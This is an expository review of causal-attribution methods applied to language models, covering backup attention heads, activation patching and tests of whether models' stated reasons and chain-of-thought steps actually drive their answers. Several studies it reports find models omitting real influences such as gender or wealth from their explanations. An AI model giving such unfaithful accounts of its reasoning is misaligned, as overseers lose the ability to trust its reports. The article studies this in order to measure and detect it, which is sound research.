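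The NESS test can give questionable results when causes come in amounts. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half of a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Julie's dose is enough alone, so Jane's isn't a necessary element of any sufficient set, and under the NESS test it isn't a cause of Bob's death. The result would be the same if Jane had given 99% of a lethal dose, which Dyrkolbotn finds hard to defend. The same problem would arise with a filter that adds up points and flags any message that reaches 100. If one passage earns 100 points and another earns 99, the NESS test implies that the second passage contributed nothing.

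The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a different approach in a series of definitions that began in 2001. The tester holds some other factors at chosen values, called a **contingency**, and checks whether the outcome then depends on the candidate cause. The first two definitions allow the chosen values to differ from the actual ones, within limits. The tester can therefore suppose that the slur is absent. The flag then depends on the threat, so the threat is a cause.

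Halpern's simpler 2015 definition lets the tester hold other factors fixed only at their actual values. The tester can't treat the slur as absent while testing the threat, so the cause is the pair {A, B}, and the threat is part of it. For this filter, the causes under the 2015 definition are exactly the minimal flipping sets.

Freezing is most useful for preemption. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so the tester holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle now survives, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw does not count as a cause, whichever facts the tester holds fixed.

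Dyrkolbotn objects that the 2015 definition makes one person's responsibility depend on another person's options. If Julie could have given only a half dose or a full one, Jane's half dose counts as part of the cause of Bob's death. If Julie could also have given nothing, Jane's dose no longer counts, because changing Julie's dose alone would have saved Bob. People who test AI models face the same problem when they choose replacement values, because allowing a new value for one factor can change whether another factor counts as part of a cause.

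Researchers have published dozens of variants of such definitions, typically by finding an example that an existing definition gets wrong and then patching the definition. Beckers doubts that this can produce agreement, because there are too many examples and people's intuitions about them differ. He instead built 12 definitions from six notions of sufficiency and two of necessity. One turned out to be equivalent to Halpern's 2015 definition, which therefore captures a version of the NESS idea. He argues that the two earlier definitions do not capture it.

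All of these approaches still require searching for groups to remove, backups to disable or values to hold fixed. Freezing values also requires access to the steps between input and output, which researchers have when they study the inside of a network whose parameters they hold.

### Backups inside language models

Much of the evidence on backups comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a shop, John hands someone a drink, and the model has to supply the recipient's name, "Mary". The team traced most of this ability to 26 attention heads, small units that move information between positions in the text. Researchers call such a group of parts a **circuit**.

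Three of these units, the name mover heads, copy the right name to the output. Wang and colleagues switched off all three by replacing their activity with its average over similar sentences about unrelated people. The gap between the right name's score and the other name's score fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Wang and colleagues labelled the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Removing the three heads together still gave a misleading result, because the group did not include the backups.

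They then designed two checks to account for redundancy. To test whether a head belonged in the circuit, they usually switched off the other heads of its type before removing it. Removing each head then changed the gap in scores by at least 1% of its original size.

To test whether anything was missing from the circuit, they switched off the same heads in the circuit and in the whole model, and compared the results. If the whole model performs much better, it contains a backup that the circuit lacks. Checking every subset of the 26 heads would take about 67 million tests, so they tested only some. They found no large differences when they switched off random subsets or whole types of head. A targeted search for large differences found some as large as 87% of the original gap in scores, so the circuit was still incomplete.

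Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they disabled one layer of attention heads, a later layer often increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect.

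They detected it by comparing two measures. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. Its total effect is how much that score falls when they disable the layer and let everything after it respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since disabling a layer could also disrupt later ones.

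Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later parts of the network restored about 70% of the loss from removing a layer. If a layer directly adds 10 points to a word's score, removing it might lower the score by only 3. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from such a small drop that a layer is unimportant. They suggest that the network is more likely to compensate for its more important parts.

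Part of the 70% came from other layers that normally push the preferred word's score down, and push less when the score is already lower. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent repair comes from this kind of opposition, which is already present in the intact model. Suppose one part adds 10 points and another responds by subtracting 4. Removing the first part also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 rather than 10. No backup took over, even though something seems to have restored 4 points. In the task with Mary and John, all seven heads that fit the paper's account opposed the preferred word in this way.

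Some backup heads do take over, though. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main heads first, then measures which others matter more. In GPT-2 small, one known backup's contribution to the gap between the names rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers were removed, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stayed near zero. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both mechanisms in Pythia-410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another, backup heads contributed more and the effect of opposing heads weakened.

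A tester who finds a small necessity effect should therefore measure what the other parts do after the removal. If a backup's contribution rises, the small effect understates what the removed part was doing, but if an opposing part becomes inactive instead, the effect is a fair measure of the two parts' combined contribution.

Redundancy is also common on a larger scale. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that researchers could remove 70% to 90% of the heads in BERT with little loss of performance. Another team kept 17% of the heads in a translation model and retained 92% of its original performance. Some of the removed heads may have contributed little in the first place, so these figures don't show that each one had a backup.

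Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. In 2024, he noted that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, because causes that act together usually add up, and each then has a measurable effect. But he explains how overdetermination could go undetected. If either of two neurons alone can push a third to 95% of its maximum activity, removing one lowers that activity by at most 5 percentage points, because both together can't push it above 100%. Researchers who keep only parts with effects above some larger threshold would discard both neurons.

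Mueller argues that a faster search does not justify missing even a few causes, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and the search would then miss the same kinds every time. He suggests searching over sets of parts, using more varied inputs, and switching inactive parts on as well as active parts off.

### Testing necessity and sufficiency inside a network

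Researchers can run both tests inside a network by copying internal activity from one run into another, which is called activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal activity. They run the other prompt, replace one part's activity with that part's saved activity, and check whether the answer moves between "Rome" and "Paris".

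Suppose the Colosseum prompt is the normal one and the Louvre prompt is the corrupted one. **Noising** copies a part's activity from the corrupted run into the normal run to test whether the part is necessary for the answer "Rome". **Denoising** copies the part's activity from the normal run into the corrupted run to test whether the part is sufficient to restore "Rome".

The two directions detect different parts under AND and OR, just as the two tests did with the message filters. This table adds two other rules and shows which parts have a noticeable effect when a researcher changes them one at a time:

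| How the parts combine | Noising finds | Denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | Neither |
| A or B | Neither | A, B |
| A plus B | A, B | A, B |
| (A or B) and C | C | None |

Testing in both directions therefore solves the simple OR case without a search over groups, but it isn't enough when a factor has both a backup and a partner. In the last row, A and B show no effect in either direction, just as the threat failed both tests on the filter.

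A component can restore a behavior in a denoising test and still depend on earlier components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring that neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activity already contains the results of all the earlier steps. The neuron is sufficient given that activity, but it couldn't have produced the activity without the earlier head.

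The results of both tests also depend on the choice of prompts. Switching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" can show which parts of the model depend on the person named, but not which parts establish that the answer should be a country, since those do the same thing in both runs.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* uses the differences between noising and denoising to classify the connections in a network. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, and those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates. Connections that both find belong to ADDER gates, where each connection contributes separately.

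The researchers checked this on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections from the same gate. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little. The OR result comes closer to the overdetermination that Mueller had not yet seen in language models, but it doesn't establish whether the connections act together or one is only a backup.

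This classification also explains why two sensible definitions of a good circuit select different parts. The smallest circuit that can reproduce the model's answer, a minimal sufficient set, needs every connection in each AND gate but only one from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal changes the answer, a minimal flipping set, needs every connection in each OR gate but only one from each AND gate.

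Most searches for circuits use noising alone, so they usually find one connection from an OR gate or none. The connection they find can depend on the search order or the random starting point, as with the low-compute search on the filter. Combining noising with denoising made the results more consistent across 30 random seeds. Removing the combined circuits also damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone.

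Connections in an OR gate nearly always came from heads that did the same job, while those in an AND gate usually came from heads with different jobs. For example, a name mover head needed input from both a kind of head that tracks repetition and a kind that steers attention away from the repeated name. This supports the classification, because heads should do similar work when any one of them is enough and different work when all of them are needed.

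The method can mistake ADDER connections for AND or OR connections if one direction yields many more connections than the other, so the researchers required equal numbers from both. Their theory also assumes that each gate connects directly to the output, which excludes nested rules such as "(A or B) and C". The combined circuits reproduced the model's answers about as well as circuits from noising alone, and had an advantage only when parts were removed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) has since applied the same three gates to models that undergo further training.

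Even a complete set of gates would leave some causal questions unanswered, because dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, one part of a network can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first affecting the output. A researcher who tests parts only by their effect on the output may then be unable to explain how the network computed an intermediate result.

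Mueller found an example in Pythia 70M, a small model that had learned to continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis had identified an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but not its causes. When he measured effects on that feature instead of on the model's final answer, he found simpler features that influenced it, including detectors for particular numbers and for increasing sequences.

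## Checking the factors a language model names as its reasons

Before testing reasons that a language model states in its own words, someone has to match phrases such as "the client's long-term plans" to parts of the input. Pawar and colleagues avoided this problem by making models choose their reasons from a fixed list, such as the 18 fields in a client's profile. Their procedure has five steps:

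1. Write a list of the factors that the model may cite.
2. Give the model the full input, and record its output and its reasons.
3. Change one factor, leave everything else alone, and rerun the model several times.
4. Restore that factor, mask or remove the others, and rerun the model several times.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other factors, including those the model didn't cite.

Steps 3 and 4 give each factor its two scores:

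- **PN** = (runs that give a different output when only this factor changes) / (valid runs)
- **PS** = (runs that give the original output when only this factor stays) / (valid runs)

The fixed list makes a model's reasons more repeatable. When models could name factors freely, asking the same question again changed 93% of the three listed reasons in the advisor task and 86% in the prompt-risk task. With fixed names, the figure was about 24% in both. Part of that drop occurs only because a paraphrase no longer counts as a change. A fixed list can also leave out a real influence, such as the order in which the advisors appear in the prompt.

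Suppose a model recommends an advisor and cites the client's financial goals, age and investible assets, in that order. With three runs per edit, the results for these factors and one uncited factor might be:

| Factor | Cited | Different advisor when changed | PN | Same advisor when kept alone | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial goals | 1st | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Age | 2nd | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
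| Investible assets | 3rd | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Occupation | No | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The model ranked its three reasons in the correct order of necessity but left out occupation, which had a higher necessity score than two of them. It swapped goals and age when the factors were ranked by sufficiency, though no factor it left out scored higher than any of the three it named. Choosing the strongest factors and ranking them correctly are separate abilities, so a tester has to check both.

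### How well models choose and rank their reasons

Pawar and colleagues tested eight models on 100 client profiles and 100 risky prompts. Four of the eight were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The others were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

They compared the order of each model's three reasons with the order of the scores, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and it averages 0 for random orders. They also counted how often an uncited factor scored higher than the weakest cited one. These are the averages across the eight models:

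| | Advisor choice | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Uncited factor beats weakest cited one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Uncited factor beats weakest cited one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

With three reasons and no ties, swapping two adjacent reasons gives a correlation of 0.5. The advisor rankings had a lower average correlation than if the models had made one such swap every time. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 (necessity, prompt risk) to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash (sufficiency, prompt risk).

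Models had to give a single ranking after considering both whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether the factor alone would determine the outcome. No ranking could have matched both the necessity and sufficiency scores perfectly, because the two orders of the cited factors agreed only weakly in the advisor task and somewhat better in the prompt-risk task, where their correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.87 across models. Asking for two separate rankings would be a fairer test.

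Pawar and colleagues also exclude a response from the average correlation if its three factors all have the same score, because there is no order to compare. This leaves out every response in which all three factors have backups and therefore score 0 on necessity.

The omission rates are easier to interpret alongside the number of alternatives. A client profile has 15 uncited fields, any of which could outrank the weakest cited one. A risky prompt contains only three or four risks, so a model that cites three of them leaves out at most one. Picking three of a profile's 18 fields at random would give a 1 in 816 chance of finding the top three, or somewhat more if fields tied. Compared with random picking, the models' choices in the advisor task were informative, even though most of them missed at least one of the top three fields.

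The cited reasons often left out important factors. The strongest uncited field in the advisor task had an average PN of 0.698, close to that of the first cited field (0.731) and above those of the second (0.583) and third (0.482). Its average PS, 0.492, was higher than that of any cited position. Some of this strength may be due to chance, since the highest of 15 scores based on three runs each will tend to be too high.

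In the prompt-risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts (text meant to get around a model's safety rules) more often than any other risk that was present. But by both measures, harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. A reviewer who counted citations would misjudge which risks mattered most.

### Does more reasoning help?

GPT-5.4 left out fewer sufficient factors when it reasoned more, but it did not steadily get better at ranking the factors it cited:

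| Reasoning effort | Advisor: more sufficient factor left out | Prompt risk: more sufficient factor left out | Advisor: order vs necessity | Advisor: order vs sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

This pattern comes from one model and may not hold for others. The Claude models show the same difference between choosing reasons and ranking them. In the advisor task, Opus 4.6 left out a more necessary factor less often than Sonnet 5 (51% against 64%), but Sonnet 5 ranked its reasons much better.

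Changing the instructions helped less. Pawar and colleagues tried four prompts that made models work harder on their reasons, for example by criticising and revising a first draft, but none consistently brought the rankings closer to the necessity scores. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar problem with explanations in which a model edits an input to change its own decision. One prompt led models to make smaller edits that matched people's reasons more closely, but these edits were less likely to change the decision. Larger models were better at finding edits that changed the decision.

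Asking for more than three reasons may not solve the problem either. In a pilot with 40 cases per task, GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked every available factor. In the advisor task, a factor ranked below third had a higher probability of necessity (PN) than one of the top three in 55% of responses.

### How the edit affects the scores

For client profiles, the main necessity test replaced each value with the most different valid one. Pawar and colleagues compared this with replacing the value with "unknown", using Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Average PN scores for the first, second and third reasons were 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 with the most different values, and 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254 with "unknown". The order of the averages was the same, so either edit works for comparing ranks. But if a tester required a PN of at least 0.6, the average first reason would pass only with the most different values.

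The scores also include effects of wording. When the researchers replaced a risky passage with another about the same kind of risk, the rating still changed in about 31% of runs for the first-ranked risk, 33% for the second and 31% for the third. Replacing the first-ranked passage with one about a different kind of risk changed the rating in 71% of runs. To test a claim that the kind of risk mattered, a tester should compare the 71% with 31% rather than with zero.

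The sufficiency test has a different weakness. In the advisor task, it masks all but one of the client's fields, so low scores could partly reflect how models handle nearly empty profiles. For risky prompts, the test always keeps the ordinary request, so a passage counts as sufficient only together with that request.

Both tasks used synthetic inputs with randomly combined fields, whereas real clients' details would be related to one another. The more serious gap is that the researchers scored factors one at a time. Even when they compared sets of cited and uncited factors, they averaged the individual scores instead of changing or keeping a whole set. Two facts that mattered only in combination, such as being close to retirement and owning a business, would each get a low PS even if together they fully explained the choice.

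### Comparing what matters with what the model mentions

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) let models explain their answers in their own words. A second language model then identified the concepts in each question, edited them one at a time, and judged which concepts each explanation gave as reasons for the answer.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations often mentioned age and skills, but never gender.

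Their method gives each concept two numbers and then compares them:

- The **causal effect** is how far the model's distribution of answers shifts when the concept changes, averaged over the replacements.
- The **explanation-implied effect** is the share of explanations that credit the concept.
- **Causal concept faithfulness** is the correlation between these two numbers across the concepts in a question.

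The causal effect measures necessity, and the method has no sufficiency test. The causal effect is more sensitive than PN in one respect, because it can detect a change in the answer probabilities even when the most common answer stays the same.

On 30 questions designed to bring out social bias, with 50 responses to each version of a question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap too much to conclude that the older GPT-3.5 was the most faithful.

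A good overall score can also hide a serious omission. One question described a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, and asked which man was generally incompetent. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had the largest effect (0.37). But only 2% of the explanations mentioned the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.28.

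Two edits to this question revealed different hidden influences, so a tester who used only one edit would have missed one of them. All three models originally answered "undetermined" almost every time. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. Mentioning wealth had apparently made them more cautious, although their explanations mentioned only the question's ambiguity. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich.

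The method changes one concept at a time, so it can also miss concepts that back each other up, such as two symptoms that each point to the same diagnosis. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails on related concepts and suggest changing several together.

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation **unsound** if it cites a factor that had no effect on the answer, and **incomplete** if it omits one that did. They try to fix incompleteness by changing the answer instead of the explanation. After the model responds, a second model removes from the question every concept that the explanation didn't cite as a factor, and the first model answers the shortened question from scratch.

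The same edit is used to test whether all the cited concepts together are sufficient. Luo and colleagues give the user the new answer, but a tester could compare it with the original. If the answer has changed by more than it would in an ordinary rerun, the cited concepts weren't enough to preserve the original answer.

On social-bias questions, the method reduced the number of influential but rarely credited concepts from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B, but did not reduce it for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The smaller model credited different concepts each time it answered, so the method removed different concepts from one run to the next, and new hidden influences replaced the old ones. Before testing a model's free-form reasons, it is worth asking the same question several times to see whether the reasons stay the same.

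### Working out the reasons from many choices

Another approach is to infer what matters to a model from its past choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two options, such as drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on another 100:

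log-odds of choosing A = constant + sum of (weight × A's advantage) over the four attributes

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.9, and the constant is zero. Drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and the other attributes are equal. Efficacy contributes 1.2 towards A, and safety contributes 1.8 towards B. The formula predicts B, with safety as the main reason, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

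Across four model families, each with two reasoning settings, the formulas predicted 80.4% of choices. The attribute the model named matched the formula's main reason only 61.0% of the time. Models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they weren't naming attributes at random.

The 61.0% probably understates how often the models name their main reason. The formula's main reason always supports the option the formula predicts, so when that prediction is wrong, the reason supports the drug the model rejected, and the model is unlikely to have named it. If the model's stated reason never matched the formula's in those cases, it matched in about 76% of the rest (61.0/80.4). Close calls account for some of the remaining disagreement. When Freedman and Toni instead looked for the main reason behind the option the model chose, the model named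 a different attribute in 42% of the closest quarter of cases, but in only 11% of the clearest quarter.

The researchers also ran a necessity test in three settings, because comparing a stated reason with the formula's tests neither necessity nor sufficiency. In 314 cases where the two reasons differed, removing the formula's reason changed 59.2% of choices, while removing the model's stated reason changed 36.0%. The formula was usually better at identifying what would change the choice, but the stated reasons clearly had some influence too. Because the researchers removed one attribute at a time and never kept only one, they could not tell whether a stated reason that failed this test would have been enough by itself.

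Results can be better when models describe their general preferences instead of explaining one choice. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on example choices that followed random weights, such as a strong preference for low ceilings in a flat, without ever stating the weights. The weights the models then reported correlated with those inferred from their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Before this training, the models' reports had almost no correlation with the new weights, so common sense can't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for preferences not covered in that training. But a model could describe its usual preferences well and still give the wrong reason for a particular choice.

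### Testing the evidence that a model cites

When a model answers from documents, its reasons may be paragraphs, which a tester can remove or keep without rewriting anything. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Explainability of Chain of Thought for Large Language Models*, did this with 2,417 questions that each required two to four steps of reasoning. Each question came with 20 paragraphs, and the models listed the ones they had used in their chains of thought. The researchers then edited the paragraphs and asked again. This table shows how often the answer stayed the same:

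| Edit | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Qwen3-Next-80B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the cited paragraphs | 64.0% | 55.6% | 66.6% |
| Keep the same number of random paragraphs | 7.4% | 8.6% | 12.8% |
| Remove the first cited paragraph | 26.5% | 24.6% | 41.8% |
| Remove all the cited paragraphs | 6.5% | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Remove one uncited paragraph | 47.1% | 59.1% | 73.1% |

Chen and colleagues expected the first row to be close to 100% and conclude that the cited evidence is insufficient, but the last row casts doubt on that conclusion. After a single uncited paragraph was removed, the model gave the same answer only 47% to 73% of the time, about as often as when it saw only the cited paragraphs. Much of the shortfall may therefore come from asking again, not from missing evidence. Random sampling is probably not the main cause, since setting the temperature to 0 gave similar results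 for the main tests. But the second prompt dropped the request to think step by step and added an instruction to answer "unknown" if the text was not enough. Using this prompt with all 20 paragraphs would show how many answers change when nothing is removed.

Keeping the cited paragraphs still worked far better than keeping random ones, and removing the cited paragraphs changed many more answers than removing uncited ones. The evidence that models relied on the cited paragraphs is therefore stronger than the evidence that those paragraphs were insufficient.

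Chen and colleagues also looked for other statements that could support the same answer. In one example, the model must say what kind of animal Xiao Liwu's mother is. One paragraph names the mother as Bai Yun, and another says that Bai Yun is a panda. But the mother's name also follows from two other statements, that Xiao Liwu is Zhen Zhen's full sibling and that Zhen Zhen's mother is Bai Yun. Removing the paragraph that names Xiao Liwu's mother may therefore leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used that paragraph.

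To allow for this, they removed the first cited paragraph, asked again, and then removed the first paragraph the model cited in its new answer. For Llama 4 Maverick, the share of unchanged answers fell from 41.8% to 26.1%. Some of the answers that still didn't change may have come from the model's memory, which editing the paragraphs can't remove. A tester could estimate how many by asking the questions without any paragraphs, or avoid the problem by using invented people and places.

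## Checking the steps of a chain of thought

A chain of thought is an unusual explanation because the model reads it before answering. A tester can therefore edit it without changing the question and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of this kind, and researchers still compare newer tests with them.

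### Four early tests

Lanham and colleagues gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains for each question. The chains had four sentences on average, and each sentence counted as a step.

| Test | Edit | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the chain off after a given step and ask for the answer | Whether the later steps are necessary, and whether the earlier ones are sufficient |
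| Adding mistakes | Put an error in one step and let the model write the rest | Whether that step's content is necessary |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening steps and let the model write the rest | Whether the meaning is sufficient without the original wording |
| Filler | Replace the chain with rows of dots | Whether extra computation is sufficient without any reasoning in words |

Early answering tests sufficiency and necessity at once, because removing the later steps leaves the same text as keeping only the earlier ones. The question always stays, so "sufficient" here means sufficient together with the question.

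In one example of an added mistake, the question said that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those people own at least four. In its chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, the right answer. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the chain. The model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. It followed the altered step even though the question still contained the correct figure.

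For the first two tests, Lanham and colleagues calculated roughly the average share of answers that changed, across all the places where they cut or edited the chain:

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
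| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model relied heavily on its chains for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions. How much it relied on them was also separate from how much they helped, since chains barely improved accuracy on the logic questions, yet editing them changed many answers. The scores for added mistakes are probably a little low, because another model wrote the mistakes and up to a fifth of them may not have been plausible errors.

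The other two tests checked whether chains help for hidden reasons. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy on any task, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals, which makes it unlikely that the wording carried a hidden code.

Larger models generally relied less on their chains. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models changed fewer answers when they were larger or the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a capable model often computes the answer before it writes anything. A low reliance score can therefore mean that the question was easy.

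### Unlearning the knowledge behind a step

Deleting a sentence from a chain of thought does not remove its information from the model. For example, a model can still use the fact that Canberra is in Australia after the step containing it is deleted.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Tutek and colleagues introduced in 2025 to get around this. The tester retrains the model to forget the knowledge used in one step, checks whether its answer changes, and then starts again from the original model for each remaining step. If the answer changes for only one of four steps, the chain scores 0.25. This tests whether the knowledge used in a step is necessary for the answer, whereas early answering tests whether the model needs to write the step down.

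The method applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain. This restriction separates faithfulness from the improvement in accuracy that a chain can bring. But on these same questions, the chain would count as unnecessary under early answering with the whole chain removed. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same chain, because a model may need to know a fact without needing to write it down.

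Unlearning requires access to the model's parameters, and it is slow. Wang and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per question for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 0.22 on average on LogiQA. It can also damage related knowledge, so a tester should check that the model still answers other questions correctly.

### Scoring each step on both criteria

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, a paper first posted in October 2025 and later revised, test every sentence of a chain for both necessity and sufficiency. Their procedure has four steps:

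1. Run the full chain and record the model's answer.
2. Cut the chain off after the step being tested, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of that same answer.
3. Alter the step by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3 from its numbers, and record the probability again. If the step has no numbers, delete it.
4. Alter the numbers in all the earlier steps, then repeat both measurements.

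This gives two differences, which the researchers combine into a **True-Thinking Score (TTS)**:

- Necessity part = P(answer with the step intact) − P(answer with the step altered), when the earlier steps are intact
- Sufficiency part = the same difference, when the earlier steps are altered
- TTS = (|necessity part| + |sufficiency part|) / 2

The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer still counts as one that the model uses.

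Suppose a model has to work out how many pens are in 15 boxes of 12. Its first step is "15 × 12 = 180". Its second is "Check: 10 × 12 = 120, 5 × 12 = 60, and 120 + 60 = 180". These invented probabilities show how the check might score:

| First step | Chance of answering 180, check intact | Chance of answering 180, check altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 (necessity part) |
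| Altered | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 (sufficiency part) |

The TTS is (0.01 + 0.65)/2, or 0.33. The check would look useless under a necessity test alone, but it usually restores the correct answer when the first calculation is wrong. Each step is a backup for the other, like the threat and the slur in the OR filter. The high sufficiency part shows only that the model can use the check, since it may have relied on the first step alone in the original chain.

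The opposite pattern occurs when a step depends on an earlier result. Altering "Now subtract that total from 500" can make the answer wrong if the total is right, but keeping it can't produce the right answer if the total is wrong. This step has a high necessity part and a sufficiency part near zero. The combined score doesn't show which pattern a step has.

Zhao and colleagues found that the sufficiency and necessity parts of the score often differed for the same step. They also found some evidence inside the models that both parts are useful. They measured the average difference in internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added or subtracted it while a model read other steps, to make the model use those steps more or less. This changed 38.0% of predictions in one test and 62.5% in another when they chose the steps by their full TTS, compared with 10.0% and 41.6%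 when they used the necessity part alone.

### How many steps score near zero?

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer, and they count the steps with a TTS of 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, every one of the newer models they report had many such steps:

| Model | Share of steps scoring 0.005 or less |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | Nearly 60% |
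| Kimi-K2.6 | About 35% |
| Nemotron3-Super-120B | Nearly 30% |

A few steps had most of the influence on the final answer. In chains that a smaller Qwen model wrote for a harder mathematics competition, steps scored about 0.03 on average, and only 6.4% scored above 0.3. Most of the low-scoring steps on MATH were intermediate calculations, but some passages in which a model seems to check its own work also scored near zero.

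These shares may overstate how much of a chain is decorative. The model must answer immediately after the step being tested, so it can't write the later steps that would have built on it. An early step that sets up an equation may barely change the probability of the final answer at that point, even if the rest of the solution depends on it. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tend to score higher. They also acknowledge that their method may miss some causal routes.

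Altering only the numbers in earlier steps can also leave the answer in them. In one example, a model simplifies an expression to cot *x* and then checks its work. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than a billionth, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. The earlier steps already contained the answer, "cot *x*", which has no number to alter, so the sufficiency part would be near zero even if the model could have used the check.

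### Removing low-scoring steps together

If low-scoring steps were backing each other up, removing many of them at once should change the answer. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains by score and removed a growing share of them. When they started with the lowest-scoring steps, they could remove up to half and the model kept most of its accuracy on MATH. Accuracy fell quickly when they started with the highest-scoring steps.

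This is good evidence that the model did not need most of the low-scoring steps, even as a group. It is weaker evidence that the remaining steps contained all the reasoning, because one of them might simply state the answer.

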